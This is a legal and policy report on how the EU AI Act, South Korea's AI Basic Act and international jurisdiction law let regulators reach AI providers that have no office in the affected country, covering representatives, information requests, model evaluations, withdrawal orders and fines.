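# Enforcing Safety Obligations on AI Providers with No Legal Presence in the Affected Country

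## What a regulator can and cannot do to a company abroad

Several governments now impose safety duties on companies that make artificial intelligence models, such as assessing risks, answering a regulator's questions, fixing dangerous faults and taking models off the market. Many of these companies serve users in countries where they have no office, staff or property. Their duties there are as legally binding as any other company's, but the ordinary means of enforcement, such as inspections, seizures and visits from court officers, depend on the company having a presence in the country. Lawyers have already met this problem in antitrust, data protection and online speech.

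Suppose a company in country A runs a chatbot on its own servers, and people in country B sign up to use it through a website open to anyone. The company has no employees, premises or bank accounts in B. The chatbot gives some users in B wrong medical advice that harms them. B has a law that covers the case, and its regulator wants to find out what caused the fault and have it fixed. The regulator may also want the chatbot withdrawn in the meantime.

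### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. In the standard American definitions, given by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law apply to people and conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to subject them to its courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish non-compliance. Country B can usually make rules for the company in A and give judgment against it, but it normally cannot enforce those rules or judgments outside its own borders.

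The classic authority on state power abroad is a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Turkey had put a French officer on trial after a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and the court allowed it. Ryngaert recounts in *International jurisdiction law* that the judges left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to events abroad. On enforcement, however, they held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey did not have to test that limit because the officer had come ashore in Constantinople.

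In practice, states claim less power to make rules than the *Lotus* judgment allows. They rely on a recognised connection, such as territory, nationality or national security. Harm inside B provides one. Svantesson, in *Extraterritoriality in the Context of Data Privacy Regulation*, gives the example of a hunter who fires a shot in Sweden and kills a man in Norway. Sweden can claim the case because the hunter fired there, and Norway because the man died there. The company in A is in the hunter's position, so B can claim jurisdiction as Norway can. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, cautions that *Lotus* concerned physical harm, and that most of the controversy since has been about economic effects and the spread of information, which can affect many countries at once. A chatbot's answers are closer to those disputed cases, though a patient who takes the wrong dose because of one clearly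 suffers a physical effect.

A court in the affected country can also hear the case if the defendant does not appear. According to Ryngaert, states rarely protest when a foreign court takes a case on weak jurisdictional grounds, but they later refuse to recognise or enforce the judgment.

B cannot send people into A to make arrests, seize evidence or carry out inspections without A's consent, because these are acts of enforcement. Azzi points out in *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a study of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), that the company's own consent is not enough. Azzi describes two inspections that went ahead. In 1996 the German data protection authority audited a US subsidiary of Citibank that had received German customers' credit card data, and the Spanish authority later audited a company in Colombia under a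 contract clause that allowed it. The host government seems to have agreed as well in both cases.

The law is less settled on demands for documents, which a regulator can send abroad without anyone travelling. Ryngaert considers it an open question whether a state may order an internet company to produce data that it stores abroad. Western states increasingly do so, but the practice is far from universal. Oxman notes that even a summons can draw a protest, because it implies a threat of enforcement. Svantesson would therefore count the power to investigate as a fourth kind of jurisdiction, whereas most textbooks treat it as part of enforcement. That seems right for AI, since a regulator can hardly decide what to order if it does not know what went wrong.

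### Bark and bite

Svantesson distinguishes "bark jurisdiction", where a state declares that its law applies to a foreign company, from "bite jurisdiction", where it can also punish the company for ignoring that law. Svantesson's article *A jurisprudential justification for extraterritoriality in (private) international law* (2015) argues that a claim of jurisdiction can be legitimate and useful without being enforceable. Singapore reasoned similarly when it drafted its 2012 data protection law. The responsible ministry admitted that it would struggle to investigate an organisation with no presence in the country, but it wanted to cover such organisations anyway, to deter them and to treat local and foreign firms alike. Ryngaert is more sceptical in *Jurisdiction* (2019), writing that states may occasionally settle for symbolic rules but normally make rules in order to enforce them.

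It is hard to measure how much a regulator achieves by asserting a law it cannot enforce abroad. Azzi cites a law firm's observation that Google complied promptly with a 2014 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which could suggest that companies fear damage to their reputation more than enforcement. But Google had a Spanish subsidiary and a large European business, so the threat of ordinary enforcement could also explain its compliance. Azzi accepts that bad publicity is unlikely to worry a small firm that does not sell to consumers.

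A better argument for taking such claims seriously is that a state can put pressure on a foreign company by acting only within its own borders. The legal scholars Goldsmith and Wu wrote that governments control offshore internet communications "only by controlling local intermediaries, local assets, and local persons". Svantesson disputes the "only". A court in B could forbid the company to trade in B, declare debts owed to it unenforceable there, or forbid B's residents to deal with it. Svantesson calls these "market destroying measures". Their force depends on what the market is worth to the company, and some would work poorly against AI companies. Making debts unenforceable, for example, would have little effect on a chatbot company whose users pay nothing or pay by card in advance.

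### Whom the rules address

Most of the terms used here come from the EU's AI Act. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether the system or model is paid or free. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into their own products. An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot.

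"Placing on the market" means making the system or model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition requires the provider to have an office in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 wording of Article 2, which covers providers who place AI on the EU market wherever they are based. If country B were an EU member, the company in A would fall under the Act as soon as it opened its chatbot to Europeans as part of its business.

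An establishment is a stable presence in a territory, such as a subsidiary or a branch, through which a company acts there. Article 3 does not define the term, but it matters in practice because an establishment gives the regulator a part of the company to deal with at home. The 2014 Google ruling shows how broadly a court may interpret it. Google's American parent ran the search engine, while Google Spain's activities made it profitable, and the Court held that this economic link was enough to bind the parent to EU data protection law.

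A company with no establishment in a territory may have to appoint a representative there, a person or firm with a written mandate to deal with the authorities on its behalf. The AI Act calls this an "authorised representative" and requires many foreign providers to appoint one. Unlike a subsidiary, which belongs to the company, a representative may be an outside firm with little more than a contract and a postal address. Azzi warns that a representative may have little influence over the company that hired it and too little money to bear a sanction.

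### What the regulator may want

Suppose that B's regulator starts by asking the company for test results, records of similar incidents, and an account of how it trained the model. The regulator can confirm that the fault exists by using the chatbot as any member of the public can. For everything else, it depends on the company to answer, and to answer honestly, because it cannot enter the company's offices in A to check.

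A corrective measure is a change to the model, or to how the company offers it, that removes or reduces the danger. The company might retrain the model, filter its answers or block children from using it. This kind of measure requires the most from a provider, since it takes engineers and time, and the next update may undo it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty technical methods for monitoring models in use, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits on them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari found that they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too capable.

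Withdrawal is simpler. *Article 3* defines it as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The chatbot company would close registration in B and block visitors with internet addresses there. This requires only an instruction from the company, with no new research, and other firms can do a rough version of it if the company will not.

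The Act defines a recall as any measure aimed at getting a system back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it once deployers have it. Deployers are those who use AI under their own authority for anything other than personal purposes, so read literally, the definition covers a hospital that uses a chatbot but not a patient who consults it at home. When a model runs on the provider's servers, recall and withdrawal are almost the same, because the provider can end both supply and use by cutting off users' access. Once users have downloaded a model, even a willing provider cannot recall it without their help. The Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal refer to AI systems, so they apply to models only by analogy.

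### The routes open to the regulator

Against a provider with no presence in B, the regulator can try the following:

- It can deal with a representative inside its territory, who receives its letters and who, under some laws, may face proceedings for the company's breaches.
- It can fine the company, though the courts of country A may decline to collect the money.
- It can pursue local assets or affiliates, if a closer look turns any up, and should then have a court freeze the assets before the company moves them out.
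- It can turn to intermediaries, the firms within its reach on which the provider depends, such as app stores, payment companies and the cloud providers that Ansari sees as natural points of control for models in use.
- It can order internet access providers to block the service.
- It can ask the home state for help, although the World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found the cross-border exchange of risk information to be one of the plainest gaps in a review of 24 countries.
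- It can count on the provider's wish to keep the market, and threaten to close it.

If a provider does nothing at all, the regulator can rely only on intermediaries and blocking, which remove the service imperfectly and cannot produce a test report or a repaired model. For those, the regulator needs the provider's cooperation or a home state willing to compel it. Most of the other routes depend on the prospect of consequences for refusing. This favours large markets, because a small country may have the same powers on paper as the EU but far less to threaten with. Svantesson observes that a company which finds an order intolerable can always abandon the market and carry on elsewhere. That is enough if the regulator wanted the chatbot gone, but it leaves the regulator without an explanation if it wanted to know why the chatbot gave the wrong dose.

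### The objection from abroad

Foreign companies complain, with some justification, that rules of this kind burden them unfairly. Svantesson concedes that nobody active on the internet can adjust to the laws of every country they come into contact with. The laws may also conflict, and Oxman asks what a company should do if one state forbids what another requires. Some states have deliberately made such conflicts more likely by passing blocking statutes, which prohibit their nationals from cooperating in the enforcement of foreign laws, and claw-back statutes, which let a company recover in its home courts what it paid under a foreign judgment. The EU, whose own laws apply well beyond its borders, also has a blocking statute. An AI provider that hands its records to B's regulator could therefore break the law in A.

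The complaint is also political. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that lawmaking beyond a state's borders violates self-determination when it imposes norms on peoples who have not freely endorsed them. Gstrein and Zwitter (2021), in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, conclude that the EU's data protection law currently relies on power to reach abroad.

The usual reply is that anyone who serves a market accepts its rules. A condition on market access is, at least formally, a rule about the state's own territory, as Ryngaert notes of import restrictions. Svantesson adds that a law that ignored harm from abroad would not protect people effectively and would put the domestic firms that comply at a disadvantage. Self-determination seems to support B's position as much as A's, since the people of B also have a right to decide which laws govern them at home.

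The case for applying a country's law to a foreign company is convincing where the company chose that country's market. Azzi lists the signs of this choice that count under the GDPR, including the use of a member state's language or currency. The case is weaker where a website is merely reachable from the country. An American court once took jurisdiction over a Canadian site because Americans could get in by declaring that they lived in Canada. By that standard, a provider must keep a country's users out or accept its law, which is not much to ask of a company that runs its model on its own servers and can filter visitors by location. Orders to change the model itself are harder to defend on these grounds because one model usually serves every country. If one country has it retrained, the answers change in other countries too, unless the company maintains a separate version for the country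 that gave the order.

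## The representative that AI laws require: the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Since August 2025, the EU has required foreign providers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative there. South Korea introduced a similar duty for larger foreign AI companies in January 2026. Both laws give the regulator a domestic contact but don't give that representative any control over the model.

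### Which foreign providers the AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the AI Act covers foreign providers that place AI on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024, in AGORA, a public database of AI laws). In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) give the example of a credit score that a company in Lagos calculates and a European lender relies on. They consider the meaning of "used" in the EU an open question.

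This output rule covers systems but not general-purpose models, and it fits poorly with the duty to appoint a representative, which arises when a provider makes a high-risk system available on the EU market or places a general-purpose model on it. If the company in Lagos sent the lender its scores without supplying the system that calculates them, the Act, read literally, would bind the company without requiring it to appoint a representative. *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act*, a sales page from Prighter, a firm that sells representation, says that foreign companies need a representative if anyone in the EU uses their model's output, which is more than the text requires.

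The lawyer Friedl explains that only providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems have to appoint a representative. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include education and employment. If the EU is country B in the earlier example, the chatbot company in country A needs a representative for its model if it trained its own general-purpose model. If it built the chatbot on another company's model, it needs one only if the chatbot is itself high-risk. Otherwise, EU authorities can turn to the representative that the model's maker appointed. That representative must cooperate with them when others build the model into their systems, but it has no mandate from the chatbot company.

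The gap extends to some systems that the Act bans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A foreign company that offers such an app built on someone else's model has no duty under the AI Act to appoint a representative whom the authorities could contact.

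### The two duties side by side

Article 22 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative, and Article 54 requires the same of providers of general-purpose models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 54, and its page *Article 22* includes the later starting dates set by the omnibus.

The EU AI Act uses some terms from EU product law. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the declaration of conformity is the provider's statement that it does. For some systems, an independent testing organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment and issues a certificate. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products on sale.

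| | Article 22: high-risk systems | Article 54: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint | Providers established outside the EU | Providers established outside the EU |
| When | Before making the system available on the EU market | Before placing the model on the EU market |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
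| What the representative checks | That the provider has drawn up the declaration and technical documentation and carried out the conformity assessment | That the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk |
| What it holds | Declaration, technical documentation, any certificate, provider's contact details | Technical documentation, provider's contact details |
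| For how long | 10 years after the system reaches the market or enters service | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| What it does on a reasoned request | Supplies proof of conformity, including logs the provider controls, and cooperates in reducing risks | Supplies proof of compliance and cooperates, including over systems that contain the model |
| If the provider breaks the Act | Ends the mandate and informs the market surveillance authority and any notified body | Ends the mandate and informs the AI Office |
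| Exemptions | None in the article | Free and open-source models with public parameters, unless they present systemic risk |

Article 22 also gives the representative a role in registering the system in an EU database. If the provider registers the system itself, the representative must ensure that certain details are correct.

### How the omnibus changed Article 22

The omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 22 but did not change the article's wording. The rules for the sensitive areas would otherwise have applied from August 2026, and some guidance, including that of Okoro and Radeljić, still gives that date. The EU's legislators justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist.

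Some high-risk systems will remain exempt from the duty after the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are treated the same way if one unit was already lawfully on sale. A foreign company that starts selling a recruitment tool in the EU in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a representative, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Few AI companies leave a product unchanged for long, so this exemption may matter less than it appears to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

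The omnibus also reduces the number of products Article 22 covers. It moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act, including Article 22. The Commission must write some of the Act's requirements into machinery law instead, but Article 22 is not one of them. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain duties because a product's own safety law already protects people equally well. Article 22 is among the duties it may limit. Limiting it could be reasonable for medical devices, since their foreign manufacturers already need a representative under a separate regulation.

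Article 54 is in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone, so it is the only one of the two duties that the authorities can rely on now. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What a regulator gains from a representative

The most practical benefit is that the regulator can deliver its demands at home. Under both articles, the mandate must allow the authorities to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". A letter to an office in Vienna, for example, avoids the diplomatic protests that, as Oxman noted, a summons sent abroad can provoke. The provider would also find it harder to claim that the letter never arrived.

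The representative also keeps a copy of the technical documentation. For a high-risk system, Friedl notes, this describes the training data, architecture and testing procedures. A regulator investigating the chatbot that recommended wrong doses could obtain the equivalent file for its model from the representative instead of from the provider abroad. The file would show how the company said it had built and tested the model, but it would probably be too general to explain the fault. The representative must supply any further information needed to show that the provider complies with the Act, but it can pass on only what the provider gives it.

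A representative cannot fix or withdraw the model. Neither article requires the provider to give the representative any power over the model or the servers that run it. The provider must "enable" the representative to perform the tasks in the mandate, which amount to checking and keeping documents, handing them over and cooperating. If the AI Office wants the model retrained, the representative can only forward the demand.

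How useful a representative is depends largely on who holds the mandate. The representative could be a subsidiary whose managers can call the provider's engineers, or an outside firm such as Prighter, which lists prices of €420 to €4,752 a year for representing model providers. At those prices, a client is mostly buying an address and a system for storing and forwarding documents.

Article 54 appears to expect more than that, since the representative has to verify that the provider has fulfilled all its main obligations. For models with systemic risk, these include evaluating the model and deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Friedl concludes that the check can require access to a wide range of internal documents. Prighter's package includes a compliance check, which its price list describes as automated. It is hard to see how an automated check could establish whether a provider had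 properly tested a model with systemic risk.

### Fining the representative

A representative that risks a penalty has a reason to press its client for answers. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the EU AI Act's rules on fines as amended in July 2026. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching certain duties. These include representatives' duties under Article 22 but not those under Article 54. A separate provision covers fines concerning general-purpose models, and its text in the European Commission's *Article 101* mentions only providers.

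The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that representatives under the AI Act may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, without distinguishing between Articles 22 and 54. The Act's text supports this only for Article 22. One possible basis for penalizing an Article 54 representative is Article 99(1), which the omnibus reworded. It requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" by operators, a term that, as Friedl points out, includes representatives. But the omnibus also gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a national authority that fined an Article 54 representative could expect a challenge.

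For breaches of Article 22, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. A firm acting as a representative with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined no more than €60,000.

Other EU laws impose more liability on representatives. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and other intermediary services, authorities can hold a representative liable for the provider's breaches. Under Article 11(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation, if a foreign manufacturer has neglected its duties, its representative is jointly liable with it for defective devices, so an injured patient can claim the full amount from either.

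| Law | Is the representative liable for the company's breaches? | Penalties for the representative |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | No | Fines possible for breaches of its own duties |
| DSA, Article 13 | Yes, alongside the provider | Set by member states, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11 | Yes, for defective devices, if the manufacturer has broken its duties | Set by member states |
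| AI Act, Article 22 | Not stated | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of its own duties |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Not stated | None specified |

Taylor Wessing observes that earlier EU laws rarely made representatives liable, while recent ones increasingly do. Article 54 departs from that trend. Liability like that in the DSA would give representatives a strong reason to refuse careless clients or demand a deposit from them. It would also make representation more expensive, which might lead some small model companies to appoint no one. And it would not give representatives control over a provider's model, such as the ability to retrain it.

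### When there is no representative

Under Article 83 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), failing to appoint a representative for a high-risk system counts as "formal non-compliance". The market surveillance authority first orders the provider to correct this. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or ensure it is withdrawn or recalled. Article 83 has applied since August 2026, but it has no effect on this point until the Article 22 duty to appoint a representative begins. Friedl adds that a missing representative can also lead to restrictions on a general-purpose model under Article 93. In either case, the authority must first contact a company that has nobody in the EU authorised to receive its letters.

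Failing to appoint a representative can also lead to a fine, though the legal basis is unclear for high-risk systems. Friedl reads Article 99(4)(b) as covering this failure, but that provision concerns the obligations of representatives, and the duty to appoint one falls on the provider. National penalties under Article 99(1) could fill the gap. The European Union has also closed the gap for most systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office may fine the providers of these systems for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) omits.

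The law is clearer for general-purpose models. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, and failing to appoint a representative is an infringement. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission would still have to collect any fine abroad.

Under some EU laws, a company benefits from appointing a representative. According to Taylor Wessing, a company that has one under the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, answers to the authorities of one member state, while it may otherwise have to answer to those of every member state. Article 54 of the AI Act provides no such benefit, because the Commission supervises model providers wherever their representatives are.

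A provider can also lose its representative after appointing one. Both articles require the representative to end the mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the authorities immediately and give its reasons. The notice is a useful warning, especially if the representative has seen documents that the regulator has not. But the regulator loses its local contact when it most needs one. Neither article sets a deadline for finding a replacement or specifies whether the former representative must keep the documents for the rest of the ten years.

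The rule also gives an outside firm a reason not to look too closely, because if it finds a breach, it must give up a paying client. Under Article 22, the firm may be fined for failing to act, which partly offsets this incentive. Under Article 54, it faces no such fine unless national penalties turn out to apply.

### Who has appointed one

Outsiders cannot easily find out which foreign model providers have complied with Article 54 because, unlike the DSA, it does not require companies to publish their representative's contact details. The representative only has to show its mandate to the AI Office when asked.

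Prighter displays the logos of Kling AI, a Chinese video generator, and MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, among those of its customers. The logos do not prove that either company has given it a mandate under the AI Act, because Prighter also sells representation under the GDPR, the DSA and the data protection laws of Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. A provider that has not announced a representative may still have given the mandate to a European subsidiary.

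### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies to designate a "domestic agent". According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview from an association of privacy professionals, the duty applies to companies that have no address in the country and exceed certain thresholds. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists them, and any one is enough:

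- total revenue of more than KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of more than KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of more than one million daily users in Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

According to the International Trade Administration, the US government agency that supplies these dollar figures, a company may also need an agent if it has been fined for defying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend a service or correct a fault.

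Cooley describes the agent as legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports. Under Article 36, the agent submits the provider's reports on safety measures for very large models. It also asks the ministry to rule on whether a system is "high-impact", roughly the Korean counterpart of high-risk, and helps the provider carry out the safeguards such systems need. When the ministry presented its draft decree in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the agent could be a company or a law firm based in Korea.

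If the agent breaks the law while performing these tasks, Article 36 of the Korean act treats the breach as the provider's own. This stops a provider from blaming its agent for a late or false report, but the party that has to pay is still abroad. The DSA, by contrast, makes the representative liable for the provider's breaches.

Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) calls Article 36 a local presence rule, which is true only in a limited sense. A law firm acting as an agent gives the ministry an address in Seoul but brings none of the provider's money or servers into the country.

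South Korea's fines are small. The maximum for failing to appoint an agent is KRW 30 million, or about $21,000. For a company with annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion, that is 0.003% of revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% would be a thousand times as much. The maximum is the same for defying a corrective order, and a company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI can be fined only if it ignores such an order. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety should worry a large company more, if the ministry can enforce the suspension.

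For now, even the small fines are on hold. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that the ministry planned a period of guidance before imposing any. TIMEWELL, in a guide for Japanese companies, says this period runs from 22 January 2026 to January 2027. Until it ends, a company that has not designated an agent can expect guidance rather than a fine. The newspaper named OpenAI and Google as examples of companies the draft decree would cover, but that does not show that either has designated an agent.

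### Size or risk

The EU rule has no revenue or user threshold. Once Article 22 applies, a foreign start-up with ten customers in the EU will need a representative if it offers a high-risk system there. A small foreign model developer already needs one unless the open-source exemption covers it. The Korean duty depends mainly on a company's size.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the Korean thresholds for requiring a representative exempt all but the largest global technology companies. This seems overstated. A company has to exceed only one threshold, and one of them is $6.6 million a year in revenue from AI services, which is modest for an AI business. The criticism applies better to companies that earn little from AI, including those that offer a free service and have fewer than a million Korean users a day.

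*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that size and location are the wrong tests. It recommends dropping the thresholds, basing stricter oversight on whether a system is high-impact, and treating Korean and foreign providers the same. Article 22 of the EU AI Act already takes roughly this approach, since its requirement depends on the system's risk, but only foreign providers need a representative.

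For safety, a test based on risk is better in principle, because a small company's chatbot can recommend a fatal dose as easily as a large company's. Most businesses can also afford a representative's fee. But the regulator has to find the companies that have not complied, and because the EU's duty has no threshold, it extends to small foreign providers that no authority may have heard of. Korea's ministry can list likely companies from published accounts and user statistics, and those companies are more likely to value the Korean market enough to reply.

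The Korean approach works least well for a small provider that causes serious harm. If the chatbot company in country A had 200,000 daily users in Korea and little revenue, it would not need a domestic agent until the ministry had fined it for defying an order. The ministry would therefore have to send both the order and the fine abroad.

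## What EU authorities can demand from a foreign AI provider, and the first requests of 2026

A representative gives the EU a place to send its demands, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them against providers of general-purpose models. It can ask for information, test a model, request changes or removal from the market, and fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office does most of this work.

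All four powers depend on the provider acting. To see how well they work against a company beyond the EU's reach, suppose again that the EU is country B, and that the chatbot company in country A trained its own general-purpose model and owns nothing in the EU.

### Asking for information

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires model providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any formal request.

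The Commission may fine the chatbot company for not answering, without first proving that the model is unsafe. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that an unanswered request leads to a second one, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

Neither letter ensures that the Commission gets any documents. If the company has a representative, the Commission can get the technical documentation from them. Otherwise it has to rely on other people for information. The lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A former engineer at the chatbot company might explain the wrong doses better than the technical documentation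 would, but the Commission cannot make that engineer come forward.

### Testing the model

If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can request access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it, or by other technical means, including source code.

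The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later set detailed rules for the access the Commission may request. This may include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see which tests the examiners run.

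The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, but it cannot access the provider's servers in country A on its own. Its examiners could use the chatbot as ordinary customers to measure how often it recommends a wrong dose and which questions cause the error, but they would not learn why it makes the mistake or whether the company knew. Even if the company cooperated, examiners in Brussels could not easily confirm that it had stopped logging their tests or that the model it showed them was the one the public uses.

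The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can probably examine only a handful of models in depth at once, and a small foreign chatbot company is unlikely to be a high priority.

### Changing, withdrawing or recalling the model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

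- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The chatbot's wrong doses don't fit this list well. Articles 53 and 54 cover documentation, copyright, information for businesses that build on the model, and the representative, but they don't require a model's answers to be safe. The Act's safety duties for models are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, and a mediocre medical chatbot can injure patients without running on one. The Commission could still ask the company to restrict the model, but it would have a clearer legal basis if it treated the chatbot as an AI system, for which the Act has separate rules.

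A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid further action by offering commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission may make those commitments binding. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can order the provider to keep the model off the market if the model risks serious damage to health or safety and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and a temporary ban arguably falls under neither.

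The chatbot company would have to carry out a withdrawal itself. If it ignores the request, the Commission can fine it, but neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation obliges app stores, cloud companies or internet access providers to act instead. The company could lose customers whether or not it complied, because European businesses would probably hesitate to build products on a model that the Commission wants off the market.

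### The size of a fine and the chance of collecting it

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 million can therefore be fined up to 37.5% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most 3%, or €300 million.

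The cap is therefore much harsher for small companies. When national authorities fine a small company over an AI system, the lower of the two amounts applies, but Article 101 contains no such rule. The Commission must take proportionality into account, though, and would be unlikely to fine a company more than a third of its annual income for not answering a letter. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

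The Commission may demand these sums, but how much it can collect depends on where the company keeps its money. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion almost certainly has assets in the EU that a member state's courts could seize, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or unpaid invoices to European customers. A provider with a turnover of €40 million that sells subscriptions by card from country A may have none. If it put the chance of having to pay the full €15 million at one in twenty, its expected cost would be €750,000, which it might well prefer to opening its model to examiners.

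The time limits help the Commission a little. The implementing regulation gives it five years from the offence to impose a fine, and another five from the final decision to enforce it. Any attempt to collect, by the Commission or by a member state acting at its request, restarts the second period, and the regulation does not limit how often this can happen. The company in country A would therefore have to take the debt into account for as long as it might want a European office, investor or large customer.

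The Commission has no obvious way to make a provider pay more the longer the provider stays silent. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but only when explaining how to set the amount. The article does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. The July 2026 amendments did give the AI Office that power over some AI systems.

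### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase with a legal meaning in the amended Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). When the AI Office investigates an AI system, it can ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company must obey a formal decision. It may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct.

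Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. The Commission still seems to have chosen the gentler procedure, since it used the title and planned a second letter. This takes longer but makes a later fine easier to defend, because a provider that ignored two letters would struggle to claim a misunderstanding.

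The first of the two strands of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about how they protect those models from theft, whether by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

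The second set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. The Act requires model providers to publish a summary of their training data. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright.

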